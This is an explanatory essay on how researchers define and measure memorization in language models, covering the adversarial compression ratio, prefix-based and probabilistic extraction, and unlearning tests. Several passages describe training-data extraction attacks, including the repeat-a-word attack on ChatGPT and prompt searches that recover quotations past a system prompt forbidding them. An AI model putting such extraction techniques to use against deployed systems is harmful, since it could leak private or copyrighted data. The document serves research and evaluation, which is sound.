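# Defining memorization by how short a prompt can reproduce a text

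## How a language model reproduces text and why memorization needs a definition

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers make one by running it over an enormous collection of writing, its training data, and adjusting billions of internal numbers, its weights, until its predictions fit that writing well. Most of what the weights capture is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual shape of a news story. But a model can occasionally output a passage of its training data word for word, and some of these passages are very long. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) describe giving a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has made public. The model then produced nearly the whole 304-page book.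 Its output matched a reference copy at 99.2%, and most of the differences were in formatting or the use of American instead of British spelling.

Researchers call the cause of this "memorization." A book-length match leaves little doubt. Most cases are shorter and much less clear, and understanding why requires knowing a little about how a language model works.

### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

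A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Fifty tokens are roughly 37 English words. A model's vocabulary is the set of all the tokens it can use. The user supplies some starting text, called the prompt, and the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The dog barked at the", "cat" will likely get a higher probability than "moon". A separate rule then picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

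A model's output also depends on its decoding procedure, the rule for choosing each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a prompt usually gives the same output every time, though small differences in hardware or numerical precision can change it. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so after "Harry" a model with the same weights may write "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another.

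Since the model works one token at a time, the probability of a whole passage is a product. For a prompt p and a passage of n tokens y₁ to yₙ:

P(y₁ … yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

This product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If every token has a probability of one half, a ten-token passage comes out about once in a thousand runs, and a fifty-token passage about once in a quadrillion. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the fifty-token passage comes out in about 60% of runs. So a model that samples will regularly reproduce a long passage only if it gives nearly every token in it a probability close to 1.

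Under greedy decoding, a passage has a probability of either 1 or 0, which can hide how likely the model is to produce it when sampling. Suppose 49 tokens of a fifty-token passage each have a probability of 0.99, and the remaining token has 0.45 while another token has 0.5 at that position. Greedy decoding picks the other token and never produces the passage, but sampling produces it in about one run out of four.

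A model's training data ends at a date called the training cutoff, and the model cannot have memorized a text that first appeared after that date. Researchers often use these newer texts when they need text the model was not trained on, but they have to check that the newer texts don't quote older material.

### Why nobody can look the text up

Even the people who build language models mostly don't know which pieces of text the weights retain, or where, as Lemley and Cooper stress. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay written for lawyers, contrasts a model with a disk, which keeps an index that maps each file to its own stretch of storage. Training builds no such index and instead spreads what the model learns over a great many weights, any one of which may contribute to many unrelated outputs. A model trained on Disney comics may be able to draw a particular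 panel even though no single weight represents Scrooge McDuck.

Researchers therefore have to infer memorization from a model's behaviour. Reproducing a text is much stronger evidence that the model memorized it than failing to reproduce it is evidence that the model did not. Lemley and Cooper ran the procedure that had worked on *Harry Potter* on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which they knew to be in Llama's training data. The model wrote plausible hard-boiled prose that was not Kadrey's. It also produced the names of Kadrey's characters, which were not in the prompt, so the weights hold something about the book. The experiment cannot show whether they also hold its sentences.

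Cooper and Grimmelmann keep apart three words that people tend to use interchangeably:

- *Memorization* is a property of the model. A model has memorized a piece of training data if it is possible, by any means, to reconstruct from it an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of that piece.
- *Extraction* happens when a user sets out to get such a copy by prompting and succeeds.
- *Regurgitation* is the output of such a copy whatever the user had in mind, so on this usage every extraction is also a regurgitation. Lemley and Cooper use the word more narrowly, for unintended reproduction only.

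Extraction requires memorization, but a model can memorize a text that nobody has yet managed to extract. In late 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began producing other text, some of which matched its training data word for word. Cooper and Grimmelmann interpret this to mean that the model had already memorized these passages and the team had only found a way to extract them. Companies can also filter a product's outputs before they reach the user, so a text can be stored in the model's weights even if the product never displays it.

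### Three places a passage can come from

Suppose a model exactly reproduces the target, which is the text being tested for memorization. The words may have come from the prompt. They may be predictable enough that a good model of English would probably write them even if it had never seen the text. Or the weights may store this particular text from training. Only the last case counts as memorization, and the competing definitions are different ways to separate it from the other two.

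A model that continues "once upon a" with "time" has learned a common opening for fairy tales, so the match is no evidence that it memorized any one of them. A longer match is better evidence, because each additional token multiplies the ways the text could have continued. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, using OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and another 5,000 from entries dated after the cutoff, gave the model the fifty tokens before each passage, and decoded greedily. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the passages it had never seen. At fifty tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. This is why the usual minimum for a claim of extraction is fifty tokens, and why a study that counts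 ten-token matches in training data alone will overstate memorization.

Three small cases show how little "the model output it" proves without some such check.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the simplest example of a match that is not evidence of memorization. If a user types "Repeat after me" and then the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, a chatbot will repeat the sentence exactly, but the prompt already contained every word. Cooper and Grimmelmann tried this on ChatGPT with the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and with a parody about the recipes of a "Starlight Diner", which they had written for the purpose. ChatGPT repeated both equally well, and Cooper and colleagues later found the same result with another model over thousands of texts. Even a program that only prints what its user types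 can "reproduce" any book this way, without containing the book.

Counting is a harder case to classify. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) mentions in a footnote that a chat model will answer "count from 1 to 1000" with the full sequence. The prompt is a handful of tokens and the output is well over a thousand, so the prompt cannot have supplied the text. The sequence surely also occurs somewhere in the training data, but a model that can count does not need a stored copy. Schwarzschild and colleagues put prompts of this kind in a grey area and set them aside, since their main concern is creative works. That is reasonable for novels, but it leaves the boundary undefined for texts between a number sequence and a novel. For example, ChatGPT has been known to list the fifty US states in alphabetical order. A model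 could put the names in order by applying a rule, but it must have learned the names.

When a model reproduces a famous quotation, it has probably memorized it, but this is difficult to demonstrate. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched for short prompts that would make Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, output well-known quotations exactly. For almost half of the quotations, they found a prompt shorter than the quotation itself. They never found one for random strings of tokens, or for sentences from news articles published after the model's training. But when Cooper and colleagues ran this kind of search on the larger Llama 2 13B, it succeeded on both Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" and a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after that model's cutoff. Cooper and colleagues note that Llama 2 may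 well have memorized the Gretzky line. The successful search isn't enough to establish that, because the same search also succeeded on a sentence the model cannot have seen.

### Four kinds of definition and who needs one

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, list at least eight named definitions of memorization, several of them close variants. Four ideas cover most of the ground:

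- **Shortest prompt.** A text counts as memorized if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model output it exactly; the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) of Schwarzschild and colleagues divides the length of the text by the length of the shortest such prompt.
- **Extraction.** A text counts as memorized if prompting, often with the words that come just before it in the training data, makes the model produce it, either exactly or with at least some stated probability.
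- **Comparison with an unexposed model.** The degree of memorization is how much better models do on a text when it was in their training data than when it was not.
- **Bits.** A text to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits to encode, so an unusually short encoding is a sign of memorization.

The choice between them has practical consequences, most visibly in court. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of them). In most of these suits, the plaintiffs object to the act of training. Late in 2025, however, two European courts had to decide whether a model itself contains a copy, and they reached opposite conclusions. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. The High Court in London held that the image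 generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. If a model's weights do contain a copy, then downloading the model to a company server makes another one, even if nobody ever prompts it for the text.

European law gives people a right to have personal data erased, so a data protection authority handling an erasure request needs to know whether a model's weights still hold, say, someone's home address. An address is far shorter than fifty tokens, so the minimum length that guards against coincidental matches with books would exclude the strings that matter most for these requests.

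Developers who try to comply face the same problem when they check their own work. The usual method is unlearning, which means changing a trained model to behave as if it had not seen certain data. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and then made it unlearn 5% of them. After 16 steps, the model could no longer complete any of the targeted answers exactly. But a search still found short prompts that made it produce a considerable share of them, so a developer who had checked only exact completion would have reported the deletion as done.

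## The shortest-prompt definition and its authors' case for it

The search that revealed the incomplete deletion in Phi-1.5 is based on a definition of memorization that Schwarzschild and colleagues presented in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Roughly, a text is memorized if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model write it. The formal version specifies which output counts and how much shorter the prompt must be.

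Write M for the model, y for the target, and M(x) for what the model writes under greedy decoding after the prompt x. Vertical bars count tokens. The adversarial compression ratio is then

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where x* is the shortest prompt x for which M(x) = y. A text y from the training data counts as memorized if

ACR(M, y) > τ(y)

The threshold τ can be the same for all texts or vary with the text. Schwarzschild and colleagues set it to 1 in almost all of their experiments, so a text counts as memorized if a prompt even one token shorter can reproduce it.

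Their example is the line "To be or not to be, that is the question," which takes 12 tokens. The shortest prompt they found for it, "urgesTOBE quote!", takes 4, so the ratio is 12/4 = 3 and the line counts as memorized. For a 26-token sentence that begins "The power of light struck him," the best prompt they found had 45 tokens. The ratio is 26/45, or about 0.58, so the sentence does not count as memorized.

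The prompts look like nonsense because the authors' search procedure, MiniPrompt, generates them by swapping tokens until the output matches the target. MiniPrompt can show that a prompt of a certain length exists, but not that no shorter one does, so the ratios it yields are lower bounds. The *Hamlet* prompt also contains "TOBE", and the definition allows a prompt to borrow the target's words, as Cooper and colleagues point out.

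A long match does not by itself give a high ratio. If fifty tokens of a book prompt the model to produce the next fifty, the ratio for that prompt is exactly 1, and the passage does not count as memorized unless a shorter prompt also works. If the same fifty tokens produce the next three hundred, the ratio is at least 6. The match must also be exact. Llama 3.1's near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* had small differences in spelling and formatting, so the book would not count as memorized if treated as a single target, although many long stretches of it easily would.

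### From a short prompt to a stored text

In an early version of the paper, Schwarzschild and colleagues imagine that Alice wants to send Bob a text using as little data as possible, and that both have a copy of the same language model. Alice sends only the prompt x*, and Bob runs the model on it to get the full text. In the *Hamlet* case, Alice sends 4 tokens and Bob gets 12, so Bob's copy of the model must have supplied what was missing from the message. The model got its contents from training, so the authors conclude that if the text was in the training data, the weights must store it in some form.

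The analogy also explains why 1 is a natural threshold. A chat model will repeat any text on request, so Schwarzschild and colleagues reject the definition on which a text is memorized if *some* prompt produces it. They say that definition could label every text in the training data as memorized. Using a ratio avoids this problem, because a prompt that contains the whole target plus an instruction to repeat it is longer than the target and so scores below 1.

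A model that supplies the rest of a text has not necessarily stored it, because general knowledge of English should also let a prompt leave some words out. Schwarzschild and colleagues recognize this, and describe memorization as compression "beyond what language models can do with typical text". Their argument therefore depends on the empirical premise that ordinary text the model has never seen cannot be reproduced from a prompt shorter than itself. If that is true, a ratio of text length to prompt length above 1 is strong evidence of memorization. Otherwise, it may only mean that the text was easy to guess.

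The premise also matters in practice, because the definition covers only texts from the training data, and outsiders often can't find out what those were. The authors object to membership tests, which try to determine whether a text was in the training data, partly because an arbiter would have to trust the company's account of that data. Anyone applying ACR to a closed commercial model faces the same difficulty, unless a high score itself proves that the model saw the text. The search as they ran it also needs the model's weights. They left the most prominent models out of their study partly because they had neither the weights nor the training data.

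### A test for an uncooperative developer

Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote with courts and regulators in mind. In their abstract for a 2024 workshop, they state that the metric's "express goal" is to provide evidence in copyright and fair use cases. They therefore assume that a developer may try to pass the test without removing any memorized text from the model.

Discoverable memorization tests whether a model given the opening words of a training passage reproduces the rest exactly. The authors' main complaint is that a developer can easily defeat this test by instructing the model to refuse or by retraining it just enough to prevent an exact match, even though the weights may hold as much of the text as before. They call the result an "illusion of compliance." With ACR, the tester can use any prompt, including one found by searching against the model with its new instructions in place,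 so the developer has to block every short prompt that produces the text, not only the most obvious one.

They also object that the completion test misses a text whose exact continuation is the model's second choice. Another objection is that someone must decide how many tokens to put in the prompt and how many must match, which usually requires a separate set of texts for calibration. They call the test "very permissive", meaning that it lets developers off too easily.

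They reject the remaining alternatives more briefly. Comparing models trained with and without a text would separate memorization from general ability, but they consider this impractical for legal use because it requires training many large models. They also think membership in the training data is the wrong thing to measure. A comedian who performs someone else's jokes is stealing, they argue, while a newcomer who studies tapes of the greats is doing nothing wrong, even though both have seen the material.

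### Tokens instead of bits

Schwarzschild and colleagues measure length in tokens because a judge or a legislator can follow the comparison "the prompt was 4 tokens and the text was 12" without knowing information theory. An information theorist would probably use code length instead, the number of bits needed to encode a text using a model's probabilities. Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that this may be the more natural way to think about compression.

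They also think bits are easier to manipulate. A developer could rescale the model's output so that the probabilities move closer together while their order stays the same. A memorized text, whose tokens mostly have probabilities close to 1, would then become less probable and take more bits to encode, but greedy decoding would still pick the same tokens, so the ratio would not change.

One drawback of counting tokens is that a token in an optimized prompt can carry more information than a token of ordinary prose. An optimized prompt can use any token in the vocabulary at any position, while the words of an English sentence are fairly predictable from one another. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the ACR paper, puts the capacity of a 100-token prompt at roughly 1,500 bits for a vocabulary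 of about 32,000 tokens, or 15 bits per token. Suppose a model needs 4 bits per token for a plain English sentence of 17 tokens, or 68 bits in all. A 14-token prompt is shorter but can hold up to 210 bits. Optimized prompts may not use this capacity, but the workshop abstract states the principle in terms of a prompt with "less information in it", and a token count does not establish that.

To keep the units comparable, the early version of the paper rules out "soft" prompts, which are lists of numbers fed to the model in place of real tokens. Soft prompts are faster to optimize, but nobody knows how much information they contain. Some of the same researchers later returned to the idea because searching for real tokens is slow. In *Evaluating LLM Memorization Using Soft Token Sparsity*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a ratio based on sparse soft prompts as a faster substitute for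 ACR.

### Where to set the threshold

The early version of the paper counted a text as memorized if a prompt shorter than the text produced it. This test had no adjustable threshold, which the authors presented as an advantage over other tests. The published version instead uses an adjustable threshold, τ(y), and suggests several ways to set it.

One way to set the threshold is to use an ordinary compression program, which has certainly not memorized the text. Such programs can shrink English because it is repetitive, and the idea is that a model should have to do better than they do before it counts as having memorized a text. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention gzip, which is widely used, and SMAZ, a small library for short strings. The two give very different thresholds for single sentences. According to Salvatore Sanfilippo's documentation for *SMAZ*, zlib, which uses the same compression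 method as gzip, usually cannot shrink a text of under 100 bytes. The *Hamlet* line has 41 characters, so its gzip threshold would be about 1 or lower. SMAZ encodes "the" as a single byte and typically makes English text 40–50% smaller, which puts the threshold between about 1.7 and 2.

With that threshold, the prompt for a 20-token sentence could have at most nine to eleven tokens, compared with nineteen for a threshold of 1. The *Hamlet* line would still pass, but the two sports quotations that Cooper and colleagues tested on Llama 2 13B probably would not. Their prompt for the Gretzky line had 14 tokens for a target of 17, a ratio of 1.21, and the one for Brunson's remark had 22 tokens for a target of 23, a ratio of 1.05. (They also used a looser rule for success than the original paper did.) A stricter threshold would therefore remove the false positive, but also the result for a famous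 line that the model may well have memorized.

When Schwarzschild and colleagues applied the SMAZ threshold to their results for Pythia-1.4B, many fewer texts counted as memorized. They show this in a chart but give no totals. The comparison is also rough because SMAZ's savings are measured in bytes and ACR in tokens.

The other suggestion is to use the text's code length under a second language model that certainly never saw the text. This would come closest to repairing the argument, because it measures how predictable this particular sentence is to a model that cannot have memorized it. But it requires a second model and brings back the bits that the authors wanted to avoid for their readers' sake. They did not try it in the paper.

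They decline to say which threshold is right, and describe it as something regulators and litigators could reasonably adjust. Writing for general readers in *Rethinking LLM memorization*, Schwarzschild (2024) adds that the metric would give a court one piece of evidence among several, some more probative than others, rather than a binary test for deciding a suit. This role is more modest than the formal definition suggests, and is probably the one that the evidence can support.

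### What happened on Pythia

Nobody has a list of texts that a model has truly memorized, so a new definition has no answer key. Schwarzschild and colleagues say this plainly and offer sanity checks instead. They ran MiniPrompt on Pythia, a family of open models from 2023 whose training data is public, with four kinds of text:

- 100 random strings of between 3 and 17 tokens, which read as gibberish
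- sentences from Associated Press articles of November 2023, published after Pythia's training
- 100 famous quotations, which the training data contains many times over
- random sentences from Wikipedia articles that are in the training data

They expected the random strings and the news sentences to fail and most of the famous quotations to pass. The Wikipedia sentences were the open question. The results for two sizes of model, with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights and a threshold of 1, were:

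| Text | Average ACR, 410M | Memorized, 410M | Average ACR, 1.4B | Memorized, 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous quotations | 0.63 | 15% | 1.17 | 47% |
| Wikipedia | 0.38 | 5% | 0.58 | 8% |
| Associated Press | 0.30 | 0% | 0.40 | 0% |
| Random strings | 0.29 | 0% | 0.21 | 0% |

The order is as one would hope, and the two kinds of text that Pythia cannot have memorized never produced a ratio above 1. The authors take this as a sign that the method is robust against false positives. The few Wikipedia sentences that passed were mostly stock phrases found across the internet, such as a line identifying a building as a historic apartment block in Indianapolis. Replacing the search algorithm with random search lowered the share of memorized quotations from 47% to 35% and the share of Wikipedia sentences to zero, but quotations still had the highest share. Paraphrases of the quotations also scored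 much lower than the originals.

This is decent support for the premise that unseen text doesn't compress, but only for small models. The average for the news sentences rose from 0.30 to 0.40 between the smaller model and the larger one, while the average for random strings fell. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the paper gives no error bars, but a rise for news sentences is what one would expect if more capable models need less help to write ordinary prose. The search that succeeded on Brunson's remark used a model about nine times the size of Pythia-1.4B, and the Pythia results can't settle how far below 1 the average for unseen text would be for a large model.

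For the famous quotations, the authors tested two more model sizes. The average ACR was 1.36 at 6.9 billion weights and 1.56 at 12 billion, and the memorized share was 55% and 56%. The share therefore grew almost entirely among the smaller models. The average ratio kept rising between the two largest models, which suggests that the larger one mostly needed shorter prompts for quotations that already counted as memorized.

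Larger models also memorize more by other tests, and this has held up on newer models. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 open models with up to 32 billion weights, from Pythia to OLMo 3. They gave each model 32 tokens of its training data and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Within a family of models, the rate rose steadily with size. Between families, it differed by up to a factor of 100. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same size, which the researchers attributed to its larger training set. Size is therefore a poor guide to how much a model memorizes when comparing models from different developers.

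Chen and colleagues also report a "compression ratio", but in theirs a lower value means stronger memorization. They divide the smallest number of context tokens that still elicits the continuation by the original 32. In the Pythia and StarCoder families, the ratio was often 0.5 or less, so 16 tokens of genuine context were enough to produce 32 tokens of output. That corresponds to an ACR of at least 2, without any search for better prompts. For those passages, the choice between a threshold of 1 and one based on SMAZ makes little difference.

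### Three attempts at forgetting

The rest of the authors' case is about unlearning and consists of three demonstrations from 2024, all on models released in 2023.

In the simplest experiment, they changed only the model's instructions. They asked Llama-2-7B-chat for a famous quote and used the search to add tokens to the request. Two added tokens, "Iron imper", were enough to get a particular quotation that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". They then added a system prompt, an instruction that a developer places ahead of the user's message, telling the model to abstain from giving famous quotes. The model now refused, with or without the two tokens, but a new search found a different short string that brought the same quotation back. Since the weights had not changed, the model could not have forgotten anything, and a completion test would have wrongly shown a change in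 memorization.

They repeated this with five quotations and report average ratios of 6.54 with the forbidding system prompt and 4.74 without it. They also comment that the forbidding prompt seemed to make compression slightly harder, which contradicts these numbers because harder compression should mean a lower ratio. The two numbers may be in the wrong order. Either way, all five quotations had ratios above 1. These ratios are not comparable with the Pythia results, because the authors describe the quotation as compressed to the two added tokens, which leaves out the fixed request for a famous quote. Under the formal definition, x* is the whole prompt, so the ratio would be lower.

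In the second demonstration, an experiment on Phi-1.5, short prompts still brought out answers that the model could no longer complete after unlearning. The training set, TOFU, has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, so none of them could have appeared in the model's earlier training data. For the unlearning, the experimenters used gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights at each step to make the chosen answers less probable. After 20 steps, the model answered a question about one invented author's parents with a fluent sentence of the right form, but got both parents' professions wrong.

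Schwarzschild and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests to memorization that the completion test missed. That is plausible, but TOFU answers follow strong patterns, and the paper reports no matching search on a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never seen the profiles. A 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues on unlearning evaluations shows why that comparison would be useful. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 questions from a multiple-choice version of TOFU, and its accuracy improved significantly on held-out questions about other authors. The authors in TOFU are invented and separate, so knowledge of some should not help with the rest. The model must have learned regularities in how the questions and answers are written, and such regularities could also shorten the prompt needed to produce an answer.

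The third demonstration tested a claim published in 2023 by Eldan and Russinovich, who reported that a modest amount of extra training had made Llama-2-7B-chat forget *Harry Potter*. Schwarzschild and colleagues first found informal signs that it had not. The model still answered questions about the characters when asked in Russian, and it still gave correct answers a clearly higher probability than wrong ones. They then searched for short prompts. Before the unlearning, 57% of the *Harry Potter* texts they tried had a prompt shorter than the text that could reproduce it, and afterwards 50% did. One such prompt, which named the series and added a few loosely related words, produced a well-known remark of Dumbledore's. They conclude that the original strings are still in the weights.

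This result is the most persuasive of the three because it compares the same texts in the same model before and after, and general predictability should affect both measurements about equally. The method clearly had not removed most of what it targeted. The seven-point drop in percentage is harder to interpret without a sample size or an error bar.

A before-and-after comparison can still mislead when the question put to the model changes. Feng and colleagues measured ACR on Zephyr-7B and on two versions of it that had been unlearned with different methods, RMU and NPO. They used the first 100 questions from each of the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. For each question, they searched for a short string that would make the model give the right answer, and they scored the answer in three ways.

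Both unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, seemed to have achieved little when the model only had to prefer the right letter among the four. Both seemed to have worked well when the right letter had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. When the model had to write out the answer itself, RMU lowered the success rate, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model more about the subject, so the score on that last test must partly reflect something other than retained knowledge.

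Feng and colleagues, who again include three of the people who proposed ACR, recommend that developers conclude unlearning has failed if a text still counts as memorized under ACR afterward. They consider the result inconclusive if the text no longer counts as memorized, because the model may still hold the information in a form that a test for exact text does not detect.

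## Extraction definitions, from exact match to probability

In most tests for memorization, the tester gives the model some text and checks whether its output matches the training data, without searching for the shortest prompt that works. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed ACR as a replacement for these tests. Researchers have revised the tests several times since 2020, mostly by changing which prompts the tester may use and how close or how likely the match has to be.

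### The likeliest continuation of some prefix

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, set out to recover training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and first had to define what they were looking for. On their definition, a string s of N tokens is *extractable* if there is some prefix c for which

s = argmax P(s′ | c), taken over all strings s′ of N tokens

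The definition requires the model to give s a higher probability after c than any other string of the same length. Comparing every possible string of fifty tokens is infeasible, so a practical decoding rule, such as greedy decoding, replaces the exact maximum.

A lot of harmless knowledge is extractable in this sense. GPT-2 completed "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA" with 94107, a correct zip code for the city. *K-eidetic memorization* separates such cases from leaks by counting training examples. A string is k-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and appears in at most k of them. For GPT-2 an example is a whole web page, so a phone number that appears ten times on one page and nowhere else still has k = 1. The smaller k is, the more likely the memorization is to be unintended and harmful.

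The attack generated a large pool of text from GPT-2 and picked out passages to which GPT-2 assigned suspiciously high probability compared with a reference, such as another language model. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were verbatim training text, which GPT-2's creators helped to confirm. One of these contained a person's name, address, phone number and fax number. The count is a lower bound on what GPT-2 memorized, because no attacker can try every prefix.

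### The passage's own opening as the prompt

Two years later, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) took passages from the training data and tested whether the model would complete them from their opening words. In their definition, a string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains some k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model produces s from p under greedy decoding. For example, if the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. Most later papers call this property discoverable memorization, and some call it k-extractability.

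"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" uses this definition mainly because it can be applied to large models. Counterfactual memorization requires training hundreds or thousands of models. Another measure, exposure, requires thousands of generations per string and works only for strings that researchers have planted in the data. The prefix test takes one generation per passage. Even so, running it on all the training data of a model with 6 billion weights would have taken more than 30 years on a single graphics processor, so the paper uses samples of about 50,000 passages.

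The usual procedure today is:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens as the prompt.
3. Let it write 50 more under greedy decoding.
4. Count the passage as memorized if all 50 match.

A survey by Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), found that researchers predominantly use these lengths. The main alternative, common in work on the Pythia models, is 32 tokens of each. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) still uses it, but questions whether such a strict exact-match rule gives a robust definition.

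The 50-token length has an empirical basis. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared older training data with news articles written after it was collected. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe. Some recent work has used much shorter matches. Cooper criticizes one study for counting runs of five words, since a phrase like "two cups on the table" could come from any good model of English. For 24 of its 243 book-model pairs, that study reported that the model had memorized 20–51% of the book, though no continuous match was longer than 20 words.

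Natural prefixes take little compute and are also uniform. Two laboratories that test the same passage with the same lengths use the same prompt, whereas the result of a prompt search depends on how the search is run. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a toolkit for privacy audits, adds that greedy decoding makes the result reproducible, and calls discoverable extraction the most widely used measure in industry and academia.

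A natural prefix also contains no optimized information, unlike the prompts that MiniPrompt finds, because the passage's author wrote it without trying to steer a language model. It may still help by naming a character or setting a topic, but any prefix does that for unseen text as well.

A model can reproduce more text when given a longer prefix. Carlini and colleagues tested a model with 6 billion weights on a sample weighted toward text that occurs many times in the training data. It completed 33% of passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. But *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that a longer prefix exposes more memorization only where there is some to expose, and that nobody can extract an arbitrary text just by lengthening the prefix. An earlier comparison supports this. GPT-2, which had different training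 data, completed only about 6% of passages from the weighted sample, against 40% for a similar-sized model that had trained on them. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

Because extraction depends on context, a fixed prefix length misses some memorized text. Carlini and colleagues call this the "discoverability phenomenon". *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) extends the idea by comparing a continuation's probability after the prefix alone with its probability when the text surrounding the prefix is included.

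### Any prompt an outsider could write

The prefix test requires the training data, which an attacker normally does not have. Nasr and colleagues therefore defined *extractable memorization* from the attacker's position. A training example x is extractably memorized if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce x. The prompt need not be related to x.

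To measure it, they took random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, used each as a prompt, and generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models whose training data is public. They then searched that data for any 50-token stretch of the output. Depending on the model, between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was verbatim training text. Each model reproduced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token strings from its training data.

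Earlier researchers had treated discoverable memorization as an upper limit on what an attacker could extract, since the tester holds the very text that precedes each passage. Nasr and colleagues checked this on a model with 6 billion weights by comparing the two definitions passage by passage:

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extractable | 3,211 | 11,019 |

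The random prompts recovered 36% of the discoverable passages, which is a lot for an attack that used no knowledge of the data. They also produced 618 passages that the prefix test had missed, so discoverable memorization is not a true upper limit. Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding caused the misses. In the table, 30% of passages are discoverable, but earlier studies put the rate across all training data at roughly 1%.

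Schwarzschild and colleagues reject the definition because it allows any prompt, including one that contains the whole text and tells a chatbot to repeat it. The condition about access to the dataset does not prevent this, because someone who owns a novel can type out a page of it without seeing the dataset. In a footnote to their 2020 definition, Carlini and colleagues had already admitted that "repeat the following sentence" would make any string extractable, and that simple refinements would not help, since a user can also ask for the sentence in lower case. They avoided the problem by using only short prefixes.

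The objection has little effect on the results above, since five tokens of Wikipedia cannot contain a 50-token passage, but it does show that the definition is incomplete. Cooper and colleagues propose leaving the prompts unrestricted and running the same procedure on comparable text the model has never seen. A prompt that works equally well on both would then not be evidence of memorization.

### Replacing yes or no with a probability

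Schwarzschild and colleagues call the prefix test "very permissive", partly because a developer passes whenever the exact continuation is only the model's second choice. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by replacing the single greedy attempt with repeated sampling. It splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, then samples n continuations of the prefix independently. The passage is *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if the probability that at least one continuation equals the suffix is at least p. Here p is a probability, not a prompt.

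Write q for the probability that one sample reproduces the suffix. All n samples miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the condition is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

The tester can compute q without sampling by running the model once over the whole passage and multiplying together the probabilities it gives to each token that actually comes next. This definition therefore takes no more computation to test than the greedy one. Hayes and colleagues checked the shortcut on 250 passages by drawing 1,000 samples for each, and the two methods agreed.

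Two invented passages show how much the greedy and probabilistic tests can differ. In the first, each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, so greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time. A single random sample reproduces it with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and a user would need about 580 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The second is the earlier example with 49 tokens at 0.99 and one second-choice token at 0.45. Greedy decoding never reproduces it, but random sampling does so about 27% of the time, and ten samples are enough for a 95% chance. A test based on greedy decoding would therefore count only the first passage as memorized, even though users would see the second far more often under random sampling.

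Hayes and colleagues found a real case like the second with Pythia 12B. Greedy decoding matched the first 36 tokens of a suffix, but the model ranked the correct next token second, so the output left the original text and never returned to it. Given that correct token, the model ranked every remaining token of the suffix first. Sampling reproduced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

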